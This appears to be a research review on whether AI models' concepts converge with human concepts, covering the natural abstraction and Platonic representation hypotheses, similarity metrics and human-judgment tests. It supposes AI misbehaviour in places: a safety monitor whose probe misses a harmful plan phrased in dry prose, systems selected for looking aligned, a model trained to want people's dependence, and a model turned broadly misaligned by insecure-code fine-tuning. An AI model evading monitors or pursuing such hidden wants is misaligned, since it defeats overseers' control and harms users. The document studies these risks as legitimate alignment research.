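# Do AI models' concepts converge with human concepts and hold up in new situations as models scale?

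## The argument from shared concepts to safer AI

Modern AI models are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the network until its outputs score well, so what the network learns is spread across those numbers rather than written out as rules. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, want to know what goals a trained system has. When they look inside, they sometimes find patterns that match familiar words such as "tree" or "harmful". Researchers disagree about how much such a match reveals about a system's goals. Much of the disagreement is about whether models come to divide the world into the same concepts as people do, and whether the match holds in untested situations.

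Suppose a team finds a pattern inside a chatbot that switches on for harmful requests. The team tests it on ten thousand requests, and it matches human judgments on every one, so the team names it "harmful" and builds a monitor on it. But the pattern actually tracks whether a text resembles the harmful requests that people post online, with their blunt wording and mentions of weapons or drugs. Later the chatbot drafts a plan, in dry engineering prose, for a chemical plant that would poison a town's water as a side effect. The pattern stays off, so the monitor raises no alarm. A description of a model's goals in human words can fit every input that people have checked and still fail in the cases where an error would do serious harm.

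A model's representation of an input is the list of numbers that encodes the input inside the model. A concept is a distinction that a model or a person draws among inputs, and it is defined by which inputs fall under it. The human label is the word that people attach to a concept they find in a model. In the example, the label was "harmful", but the concept was closer to "sounds like a harmful request". The difference showed only after a distribution shift, meaning that the inputs the system received in use differed from those in its tests.

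A model's concept can also agree with a human one on average or, more strongly, in the worst case. Let h(x) = 1 if people would call input x harmful and m(x) = 1 if the model's concept covers it. Average agreement is the probability that h(x) = m(x) for an x drawn from some distribution of inputs. Worst-case agreement requires h(x) = m(x) for every x in the range of interest, however rarely the distribution would produce it. A model can score 99.99% on the first and fail the second. Average agreement may be enough for a system that only classifies the inputs it receives. But a system that plans searches through many options for one that scores well by its own concepts. If an option that would horrify people counts as harmless under the model's concept, a thorough search may well find it.

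The optimistic reply to the worry has four steps, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Capable models converge with one another. Researchers test this by measuring how similar the representations of separately trained networks are. There is theory here too, including the Platonic representation hypothesis, on which capable networks approach one shared statistical model of reality.
2. Models converge with people. Here the evidence consists of comparisons between models' concepts and human judgments, about objects and also about right and wrong.
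3. The shared concepts hold on new inputs. This is where accuracy on unfamiliar data matters, along with deliberate searches for inputs on which a model and people disagree. Some experiments train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's faulty labels to see whether it learns the intended concept or the faults. Others test probes (small classifiers that read a concept from a model's representations) and reward models (models trained on human preferences to score outputs) outside the conditions of their training.
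4. The system's goals are built from those concepts. The conduct of AI agents in situations that their training did not cover comes nearest to direct evidence.

Step one supports the other steps. If very different learners arrive at the same concepts, the cause is probably the world they are all learning about, so people and future models should arrive at those concepts too. The argument doesn't strictly need step one, though, since a single model that shared human concepts would be enough.

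### The natural abstraction hypothesis

That explanation is called the natural abstraction hypothesis, and its main proponent is John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who publishes on the forum LessWrong. According to the hypothesis, many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. AISafety.info, a site that writes introductions to the field, gives the example of a wheel. Describing a wheel atom by atom takes more than 10^26 numbers, but a handful of them, such as its shape and how it rotates, determine how it affects anything at a distance, whether spatial, causal or conceptual. A mind with limited computing power does best to keep the handful and drop the rest. Under the hypothesis, the concepts people ordinarily use are approximately these efficient summaries, so an alien or a superintelligence would have them too.

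If advanced AI systems share human concepts, researchers could in principle read those systems' thoughts in human terms, and perhaps edit their goals. According to AISafety.info, nobody knows whether this hypothesis is right. Results from the few kinds of mind available for comparison are consistent with it, but there are no data on generally superhuman systems, and the hypothesis still lacks a good technical definition.

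*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that shared concepts could make AI safer, and it puts odds on each stage of the argument. Wentworth starts with a molecule-by-molecule simulation of some humans. It would predict everything they do, so it would contain their values somewhere, but nobody could locate them. Trees would be just as hard to locate in a molecular simulation of a forest, yet real networks trained only to predict do contain something simple that responds to trees, often a single neuron or one direction among a few neurons. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction and that a network with limited computing power has to use it. He thought human values might work similarly, as a property of humans much as branching patterns are a property of trees, and gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a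 simple encoding of them.

In the second stage, people train the system on feedback about what they want. Any such feedback is a proxy for their values, and a capable learner might come to model the proxy (what raters will approve) instead. The hope is that a system that already has a model of human values will find it easiest to score well by using that model. The feedback must be good enough to fit human values, but noisy enough that modelling the raters directly brings no further gain. Wentworth conceded that no feedback may meet both conditions. He gave the second stage a 10–20% chance of working if the first succeeds, and the whole plan about a 10% chance in the short term and maybe 5% in the long run. He most expected it to fail through deception, by which he meant only that people who try things and keep what seems to work will select systems that look right, whether or not they are.

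One of the founding documents of this optimism therefore puts the odds at roughly nine to one against, mostly because of doubts about step four. Wentworth has since narrowed the earlier stage too. In later comments he endorsed only the claim that the inputs to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions. He gave at least an 85% probability that both this claim and the hypothesis itself are true, and said he was agnostic about whether the values are natural too. In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he added that he does not expect current training methods to point an AI robustly in any direction its builders choose. Asked where his hopes lie instead, he said he had no single specific hope, because nobody yet knows what the next paradigm in AI will look like.

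Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are much more optimistic. Their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023) puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, "a tail risk worth considering", as quoted in Steven Byrnes's more pessimistic reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). They argue that a society's basic values cannot be very complex, because nearly everyone shares them and children learn them within a few years. They conclude that a model should learn these values early, well before it could do anything catastrophic, and that a model that is already moral would help to keep itself so. Their *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) attacks a standard reason for expecting the opposite, which is that an AI that only pretends to share human aims could have any of a vast variety of goals, while an honest one has few to choose from. Even if that attack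 succeeds, it only removes a reason to expect bad goals, so the case for expecting good ones still depends on the argument that models learn human values early.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, came to a similar view while answering Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from AI. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares had argued that a system's capabilities generalize better than its alignment, so an AI that behaves well today will stop doing so as it becomes more capable. Millidge proposed the reverse in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He pointed out that reward models work even though they are often a small component on top of a large network, which suggests that judging outcomes is easy once the network understands the world. A system that judges outcomes can also be cautious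 and treat anything unfamiliar as bad, while an agent trying to get something done can't rely on that rule. He argued too that checking a proof is easier than finding one, and that people, even small children, know what they want long before they can bring it about.

The success of small reward models is evidence about their average performance on ordinary outputs. The comparison with proofs depends on the judge being able to see everything relevant on the page, as it can with a proof. That may not be true of a plan whose consequences the judge is not intelligent enough to foresee. Millidge acknowledges that a reward model can have weak spots that another model would find by optimizing hard against it. He also leaves open whose values to instil, and admits that he does not fully understand how training would instil them.

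### Whether values are that kind of concept

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, described the mind of a large AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth considered what would follow if that were true. If human concepts could not be faithfully translated into the AI's terms, training it to follow instructions would fail, as would every other approach, because nothing in the system would correspond to what the instructions mean. Attempts to read its thoughts would yield loose correlations that break in new conditions. Wentworth gave this scenario a 10–20% chance of being true.

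Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he expects the overlap between human and AI concepts to vary by type of concept. He would not be surprised to find a recognizable thought about electrons inside an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts about what one can do with things, and much less in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that holds them. His example is "easy to understand". Easiness is not a property of the environment, and a system without anything like effort might draw the concept's boundaries quite differently. He considers human values heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction. Yudkowsky and Wentworth would both predict high similarity scores on photographs of everyday objects, so only results on value concepts can distinguish their views.

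One commenter replied to Yudkowsky that anything built to predict people needs a compact description of what they want, because treating humans as pursuing goals is an efficient way to forecast their behavior. I find no rebuttal in Yudkowsky's comment, and the argument makes it likely that such a system would have some concept of human values.

 The same commenter saw no reason, by default, for that concept to shape what the AI itself pursues.

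*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (May 2026) accepts that concepts converge but questions what this proves, using an analogy from biology. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs look alike because each needed to move fast through water, but their shape also depends on having a spine. Squid hunt in the same sea but have no spine, and they look nothing like the other three. On this view, models share concepts because they face similar pressures and learn from similar data, so a change of architecture or training could undo the match. Agreement between two similar networks about apples is therefore weak evidence that the concept is determined by the world.

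The post applies this to moral concepts. Some people believe that Claude Opus 3, a model that Anthropic released in 2024, acquired a general and perhaps natural concept of good. If the concept is only convergent, it could match the human one in a great many directions and still diverge from it under strong optimization, just as a classifier can label an image a toaster when people see an apple. The post leaves open whether the concept is natural or only convergent. One commenter objected that the distinction is blurry because the pressures to predict well and save computation are nearly universal, but still guessed that the human concept of "good" is not a natural abstraction.

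### Having a concept and acting on it

Soares thinks much of this debate misses the point, because the hard part is whether AI will care about what humans want. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), he wrote that AI will obviously be able to figure out what humans want, and that nobody had disputed this. He compares the problem to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants. Humans now understand reproduction very well and use birth control anyway, so their knowledge carried over to modern conditions without making them aim to leave as many descendants as possible.

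Pope replied in the comments that Soares had misread the essay. He and Belrose had argued that human values are easy to learn and also easy to connect to decisions, so training would produce an aligned system before a dangerous one. He also rejected the comparison between evolution and the training of networks, arguing that the two differ in the mechanisms that explain their results. So Belrose and Pope do have an argument for step four, but it assumes that training will connect the easily learned concept to the system's decisions even when another concept might earn a higher score.

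*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), a post written at the AI company Goodfire, argues against that premise. Training signals always contain mistakes, and a system that wanted what its trainers meant would pass up some chances to exploit them. It would therefore score worse than a system that took those chances. Competence doesn't lower a system's score in this way, because it helps with nearly any task, including a badly designed one.

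The post then contrasts two flaws. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that answers to logarithm problems start with a 2. Eventually the rule makes a calculation for a bridge come out wrong, and a capable model traces the error and drops the rule. Now suppose that training meant to make the model nice has also made it want people to depend on it. This wish doesn't cause any calculation to fail. The model may notice the wish, but whether it tries to remove it depends on what it already values. Millidge's argument that judgment is easy does not address this second flaw, since the model could judge correctly that people would disapprove and still keep the wish.

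Experiments so far illustrate these arguments more than they test them. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported on researchers who further trained a model on a small amount of insecure computer code. The data contained nothing about enslaving humans or praising Adolf Hitler, yet the model behaved badly well beyond code. The added data was many orders of magnitude smaller than the original training data, so it is unlikely to have erased what the model knew about right and wrong, but the reported result does not establish that this knowledge stayed intact.

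Good behaviour may be harder to carry over to new situations. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained one version of a model on documents about aligned AI and another on documents about misaligned AI, between the model's general training and its final tuning. The two versions behaved differently on tests close to those documents, but scored about the same on more realistic chat and agent tasks. OpenAI presents this as an early negative result for one model, and other varieties of the training may do better.

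## Similarity measured between models

The first step of the optimistic argument is that capable models converge with one another. Researchers test this by comparing how models relate inputs to each other. For example, if one model places a picture of a cat nearer to a dog than to a bus, they check whether a second model does the same, and they average the results over a sample. They cannot compare representations number by number, because two networks may use lists of numbers of different lengths, and the 40th number in one list may be unrelated to the 40th in the other.

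Researchers can compare models within one modality (a kind of data, such as images or text) or across modalities. Two vision models can process the same photographs. To compare a vision model with a language model, which can't process photographs, researchers collect photographs with captions and give the pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model. They then check whether pictures that the vision model represents similarly have captions that the language model represents similarly. Agreement is much stronger within a modality than across modalities, and most of the recent dispute is about agreement across modalities.

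### Three similarity scores

The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score (mutual kNN) compares neighbours. Take n inputs and choose a small number k. For each input i, let N_A(i) be the k other inputs that lie nearest to it in model A, and N_B(i) the k that lie nearest in model B. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

mutual kNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

In an invented example, a vision model processes five pictures, a language model processes their captions, and k is 2.

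| Input | Two nearest in the vision model | Two nearest in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2 of 2 |
| dog | cat, horse | cat, horse | 2 of 2 |
| horse | dog, cat | car, dog | 1 of 2 |
| car | bus, horse | bus, horse | 2 of 2 |
| bus | car, horse | car, horse | 2 of 2 |

The score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.9, but the small sample makes this less impressive. Each input has only four possible neighbours, so two unrelated models would score 0.5 on average. In general, the average score by chance is k/(n − 1) for n inputs with k neighbours each. The horse is also a neighbour of the bus in both models only because the sample contains no lorry.

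Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of inputs. For each model, researchers compute a table whose entry for inputs i and j is the inner product of their representations, a number that is large when the two lists point the same way. They centre each table by subtracting its row and column averages and adding back the overall average. If K and L are the two centred tables, then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · √Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

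The score normally lies between 0 and 1. Large entries affect it most, so it mainly reflects the few directions in which the inputs vary most.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Researchers list the distance between every pair of inputs in each model, rank each list from smallest to largest, and correlate the ranks:

RSA = corr(rank(d_A), rank(d_B))

With 1,024 inputs, each list has 523,776 entries, nearly all for pairs of inputs that have little to do with each other. Stretching all of one model's distances without changing their order would leave the RSA and mutual kNN scores the same but could lower the CKA score.

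### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks grow more capable, they come to share one statistical model of reality, whatever their training objective or kind of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. In the hypothesis, images and sentences are the shadows, and models come to represent the reality that produces them. Huh and colleagues expect scale to drive this convergence, because a larger model trained on more tasks would have fewer good solutions to choose from.

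Their first experiment compared 78 vision models with one another. They tested the models on 19 image-classification tasks and counted a task as solved if a model reached 80% of the best model's score. They then grouped the models by the number of tasks solved and computed mutual kNN within each group, with k = 10 and 1,000 photographs of places. Groups that solved more tasks had higher mutual kNN scores, while the weak models varied widely. But the strong and weak models differed in more than competence. Sixty-one of the 78 were ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, and most of these had learned from various realistic and synthetic image collections. The other 17 were vision transformers, a newer design. The strong models may resemble one another partly because they share a design or learned from similar photographs.

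In the second experiment, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia to compare vision transformers with language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. They computed mutual kNN for every pair of layers, one from each model, and kept the highest value. The number of neighbours a language model shared with the vision models rose roughly linearly with how well it predicted text. CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures paired with captions, scored higher than the other vision models, but its scores fell after further training on image classification alone. Language models that matched the vision model DINOv2 more closely also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

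The highest score in this comparison was only 0.16, meaning that a typical picture and its caption shared between one and two of their ten neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01, so the overlap is not just chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with large differences still to explain.

They raised several other doubts themselves. They had not seen comparable convergence in robotics. Image and language models cannot become identical if their data carry different information, and no caption conveys everything in a photograph of an eclipse, just as no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Longer captions increased agreement, which suggests that missing information accounts for part of the gap. Systems built for one narrow task might do well with shortcuts that bear little relation to reality. Researchers also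 tend to build systems that imitate human reasoning, so models could grow alike because of their builders' preferences even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

The choice of score also needs care. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even within a modality. They switched to mutual kNN, arguing that CKA is too strict because it also counts whether two models agree on the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. Their argument is reasonable, and they reported the weak result openly, but the best-known evidence for the hypothesis still comes from a score they adopted after another had shown little.

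### Chance agreement and calibration

Raw similarity scores can rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) traced this to two causes.

The first is width, the length of the list of numbers that encodes each input. If two models are unrelated, the covariance between each number in one list and each number in the other would be zero with unlimited data, but in a finite sample of n inputs each is slightly off. CKA depends on the sum of the squared covariances, so these errors add up instead of canceling. If the lists have d_A and d_B standardized numbers, the expected sum is d_A·d_B/(n − 1), and after CKA's normalization the chance level grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the width. For the models and captions in the original comparison, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8, so the widest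 lists had about eight times as many numbers as there were inputs. Width also affects the scores of models that do share something. Gröger and colleagues proved that, in an idealized case with a fixed sample, CKA approaches 1 as width grows, however weak the true similarity.

The second cause is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers usually score every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. The highest of many noisy scores tends to exceed their average, and the gap can grow with the number of layers.

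Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. They pair each picture with a random caption, apply the same shuffle to all layers, and repeat the whole search for the best layer pairing. Many repetitions show what the procedure yields when no true relation exists. They set a threshold c that a shuffled score exceeds at most 5% of the time, and rescale the observed score s:

calibrated score = max((s − c) / (1 − c), 0)

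Suppose a small model scores 0.40 against a threshold of 0.30, and a large one scores 0.50 against a threshold of 0.42. The large model's raw score is 25% higher, but both models have a calibrated score of about 0.14.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 Wikipedia items. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For another global measure, which rotates one set of representations onto the other and measures the remaining mismatch, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mutual kNN it stayed near 0.85, because the chance level of mutual kNN is k/(n − 1) regardless of the models' width. Here that is below 0.01, so calibration removes almost nothing.

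Two models can agree on which inputs are neighbours without agreeing on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues found no alignment after calibration when they used a version of CKA that responds mainly to distances between close inputs. They therefore proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge only on which inputs lie near each other. It is a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis and compatible with the earlier results, since two models that matched in all distances would also match in neighbours. They add that similarity scores have no known true scale, so their results can show whether there is evidence of convergence but cannot prove convergence.

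### Larger galleries

In the invented example, the bus had a horse for a neighbour because nothing more similar was available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, suspected that a set of 1,024 Wikipedia items was also too small to contain close matches. They kept those items as queries but enlarged the gallery, the collection from which each query's neighbours come. With about a thousand items, both models might match a car with some other vehicle. With a million, the vision model can match it with a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model matches it with a caption about the same make of car, so their neighbours differ even though both choices are sensible.

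Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA. At k = 10, mutual kNN fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, and at k = 1 it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The larger gallery came from a different collection of web images, so density was not the only change. But pairs of models within one modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 when the gallery was enlarged in the same way, so the fall is mostly specific to the comparison between pictures and text. Similar tests on text with video and text with audio, using up to 100,000 items, also showed agreement falling as the gallery grew.

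The result depends on what counts as a neighbour. Ten items out of 1,024 are about 1% of the gallery, whereas ten out of 15 million are less than a ten-thousandth of 1%. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items at every gallery size, agreement stayed stable. They conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. On this reading, the "local" agreement that survived calibration was not very local, since Gröger and colleagues also used the nearest ten of 1,024.

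Enlarging the gallery to a million items, with k = 10, also removed the trend for stronger language models to match DINOv2 better than weaker ones. The trend returned when k was again set to 1% of the gallery.

Koepke and colleagues then used the original 1,024 items to test whether the trend had continued in newer models. They evaluated 55 language models, concentrating on those that beat the original study's strongest model on at least one benchmark. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend line predicted the newer models' agreement with vision models less accurately than guessing their average would have, and agreement seemed to level off. This held when they excluded models trained further after the basic text-prediction stage. The old trend partly continued on HellaSwag and Wikitext, two measures closer to text prediction, but HellaSwag has little room left to separate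 recent models. Results were similar across all four sizes of the vision model DINOv2, but the comparison used a fixed set of vision models, so larger gains might appear if language and vision models improved together.

A photograph can be accurately described in many ways, and one description can fit many photographs. When Koepke and colleagues added more generated images for each caption, or more captions for each image, mutual kNN fell again. They treat this drop as a limitation of the score rather than evidence of a deeper mismatch. If an image has a dozen near-copies, those copies will be among its nearest neighbours, but its single caption has no corresponding group of neighbours.

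To test whether language and vision models differ because captions leave out information or because the models organize it differently, the study gave language models captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into a thousand classes. The ceiling was the agreement between two good vision models on the same pictures. Agreement between pictures and text reached 83–92% of that ceiling in CKA but only 51–58% in RSA. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100–250 words, so lack of detail does not seem to explain the rest of the gap.

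The two scores differ because CKA mostly reflects a few large directions of variation. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three largest directions, RSA between pictures and text was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they restored the smaller ones. The two models order inputs differently along those smaller directions, though each model's order is consistent.

Agreement on the order of items within a single ImageNet class reached 77–85% of its ceiling, well above the share for all items together, so the models do not simply share coarse structure and lose fine structure. Koepke and colleagues set the ceiling partly with DINOv2 and DINOv3, which they count as different families although these are two generations of the same line. A less closely related pair might have set a lower ceiling.

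### Links, distances and the order of the criteria

After calibration, the trend in mutual kNN remained and most of the trend in CKA disappeared, but these scores differ in two ways. Mutual kNN is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues tried to separate the two differences by building a global score that ignores exact distances.

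One study compared models using the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that joins all n inputs into one network with the smallest total length. Its similarity score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and overlap generally rose with model size. Across pairs, this score had a rank correlation of 0.968 with mutual kNN.

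Then they required the lengths of the shared links to match too. They gave each shared link a weight

w = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

where D_A and D_B are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. At τ = 0.01, a link whose lengths differ by 1% keeps about 37% of its weight, and one whose lengths differ by 5% keeps less than 1%. At that setting, agreement fell to under 6% of its earlier level both for neighbours and for tree links.

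Part of this fall comes from the test itself, because a strict enough test would remove any pair that did not match exactly. The trend with model size is more informative, and it flattened as the test became stricter, in both the local and global versions. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are linked, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart the inputs are. They note that a spanning tree captures only one kind of global structure.

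In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues argue that much of this conflict comes from applying tests of different strength. They call one test stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first must also pass the second. The strongest test is exact agreement on all distances between inputs. This implies agreement on the order of all distances, which implies that each input has the same ranking of the others, which implies the same nearest neighbours. The order of all distances also determines the spanning tree, but spanning trees and neighbour sets don't determine each other. The Platonic hypothesis claims exact agreement on distances, but its main evidence is agreement on nearest neighbours, one of the weaker tests.

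The lattice representation hypothesis is named after the mathematical term for such an ordering. Its first part is that the set of criteria a pair of models passes describes what the two share. I think this is more a way of sorting claims than a prediction about networks.

 The objections that Shi and colleagues raise against the earlier studies have more content.

They argue that part of the collapse in the test with larger galleries is a change of scale, because a fixed k covers shorter distances as the gallery grows. On photograph collections growing from 256 to 16,384 items, the median score between vision and language fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 at k = 10, but scores were nearly stable when k covered a fixed share of the items. Koepke and colleagues had found the same stability, so the two papers disagree more about how to describe the data than about the data themselves. The change of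 scale does not explain why scores fall faster for some pairs than for others. These results imply that doubling the number of items lowers the score by about a third for vision–language pairs, by about 14% for pairs of vision models, and hardly at all for copies of one language model trained from different random starting points.

Shi and colleagues have a stronger objection to the spanning-tree result. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the shared links in the pairs they studied. The score is meant to capture global structure but therefore mostly measures local structure, which would explain much of its close match with mutual kNN. The remaining links overlapped more than chance in at least 93% of pairs, so some global structure is shared, but they could not establish that this overlap rises with model size, which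 leaves convergence unsettled.

They also question how Gröger and colleagues calibrate CKA, because the calibration is applied to the maximum over all layers. If the best match between two models occurs at a layer with a chance level of 0.05, but another layer has a chance level of 0.35, the threshold will be near 0.35 and the good match will lose most of its score. In larger models, the highest chance level can grow faster than the true score. Calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 across the LLaMA models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 across the Pythia models.

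When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer at the middle or end of the network, calibration did not change the direction of the CKA trend in any of the four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The evidence is thin because they tested only three sizes each of LLaMA and OpenLLaMA, and none of those trends was statistically significant. They also predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the LLaMA trend, but this also reversed it.

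Image and text models seem to differ in which things they represent as more alike. Shi and colleagues tested 136 pairs of models to see whether both models in a pair rank all distances in the same order and merely stretch them differently, which would be a possible defence of the Platonic hypothesis. Once they had allowed for a change of scale and offset, a flexible stretch explained about 0.1% of the mismatch or less. This result is consistent with the low RSA scores of Koepke and colleagues.

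All five studies agree that image and text models share more neighbours than expected by chance, and that, with the original 1,024 items and k = 10, this overlap rises with capability among the older language models. None reports close agreement on distances between pictures and text. The studies disagree about whether global similarity rises with size after correcting for chance, and whether agreement on neighbours will keep rising in stronger models.

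Even the accepted trend is less secure than five papers might suggest. The studies are far from independent, because much of their evidence reuses the same Wikipedia items and overlapping families of language models. The trend also depends on how the representations are prepared. Transformers often have a few values so large that they swamp the rest, so Huh and colleagues cut off unusually large values in each representation. When Shi and colleagues omitted this step at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, the correlation between model size and mutual kNN fell from 0.84 to −0.92. There are good reasons to cut off such values, but a finding about categories that exist in the world should not depend so heavily on doing so.

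The well-supported part of the optimistic argument is that models agree on broad categories in ordinary pictures and captions. Average similarity across Wikipedia items barely tests whether two models draw the boundary of a concept such as "harmful" in the same place, especially for rare inputs.

### Agreement within one modality

Agreement is much stronger within one modality than across modalities. In the ImageNet test, Koepke and colleagues found RSA of about 0.95 between vision models of one family and 0.82 between DINOv2 and DINOv3. Six language models from different families agreed on the order of items within a class, with scores of 0.94–0.98. Shi and colleagues tested near-copies of a Pythia language model, which kept almost all their agreement on neighbours as the sample grew 64-fold.

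The design of a vision system may affect how similar the models built on it become. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied models that predict what a simulated environment will look like after an action. They gave predictors of the same design different pretrained vision systems as input and measured how similar the predictors became during ten rounds of training. Predictors using transformer-based vision systems grew more alike in most of the five environments, while the one using a ResNet remained dissimilar to the others. After one round, the predictors were usually less similar to one another than their vision systems were, but their similarity often rose again with further training, so training on the shared task did more than pass on existing similarity.

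Li and colleagues attribute the ResNet's separation to its architecture, but weaker performance could also explain it. The ResNet's predictor planned worst in four of the five environments, and under the Platonic hypothesis weak models can differ. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether two equally capable models with different architectures would converge.

More training data does not guarantee agreement either, at least in simple models. The second part of the lattice hypothesis is that training conditions determine which similarity criteria separate runs reliably meet. Shi and colleagues tested this on linear autoencoders, small models that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Many different internal arrangements reconstruct the data equally well. With ordinary training, none of 48 pairs of runs met their strict tests for neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite sample size.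 When they added a penalty on large weights, which leaves fewer equally good arrangements, runs agreed reliably from 4,096 training examples onward.

The pattern was milder in real image networks. With 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours even without the penalty, although Shi and colleagues had predicted unreliable agreement in that case.

The objection in the *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* post applies here, since two vision models may agree only because their designs and training photographs are similar. A vision model and a language model have less in common, so comparing them is a better test of whether the world itself causes the agreement, though people chose the photographs and wrote the captions. Vision and language models do agree, but much more weakly than pairs of vision models.

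## Model concepts compared with human judgments

Two models can agree with each other while both disagree with people. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* that an ordinary image classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because the photographs were alike in texture, colour or background. If a second classifier did the same, the two would share many of the lizard's nearest neighbours and score well on mutual kNN, but people would still group the lizard with other animals. Evidence for the second step of the optimistic argument, that models converge with people, must therefore include human judgments.

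### The odd-one-out task

Much of that evidence comes from a test in which a person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Someone who picks the flamingo is treating the suit and the car as the most similar pair, perhaps because people make both. Nobody has to rate similarity with a number, so it doesn't matter if people would use a rating scale differently.

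The standard collection of these judgments is called THINGS. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* presents 4.70 million of them, covering 1,854 objects. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* reports that they came from 12,340 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. The objects can form about 1.06 billion different triplets, so people have judged less than half a percent of them.

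To test a vision model on a triplet of pictures, researchers compute how similar its representations of each pair are. The picture outside the most similar pair is the model's odd one out. The model's score is the share of triplets on which it matches the human choice. Guessing would score 33%, and even a perfect model could not reach 100%, because people disagree about some triplets. Nearly everyone rejects the candelabra when the other two pictures show a cat and a dog, but a knife, a table and a candelabra have no obvious answer. Researchers estimated from 25 responses to each of 1,000 triplets that the best possible score is about 67%.

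### Vision models and scale

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, gave this test to a wide variety of vision models and found almost no correlation (0.099) between a model's accuracy on ImageNet and its agreement with people. Larger ImageNet models classified pictures better but did not consistently agree more with people. The training objective affected agreement substantially, while different architectures trained on the same objective agreed with people about equally. Models trained on captioned pictures, or on larger and more varied collections, agreed with people more. Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded that scaling alone was unlikely to produce concepts that match human ones.

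Changing how much weight each feature gets helped much more, because the model had the information that people use but gave it too little weight. Suppose a model describes each picture by two numbers, one for how green it is and one for how animal-like. A lizard gets (3, 1), a lettuce (3, 0) and a dog (0, 1). The inner product, which measures similarity, is 9 for lizard and lettuce but only 1 for lizard and dog, so the dog is the odd one out. If every greenness value shrinks to a tenth, the inner product of lizard and lettuce falls to 0.09 while that of lizard and dog stays at 1, and the lettuce becomes the odd one out.

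Muttenthaler and colleagues learned this kind of reweighting from human choices. They multiplied each representation x by a matrix W and took S_ab to be the inner product of Wx_a and Wx_b. The predicted probability that a person pairs a with b and rejects c is then

p = exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc))

They chose W to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. Agreement improved substantially on pictures left out of the fitting. It also improved on two other collections, for which people had arranged photographs on a screen by similarity. The models matched human judgments well for food and animals but poorly for sports-related and royal objects, especially when trained only on ImageNet.

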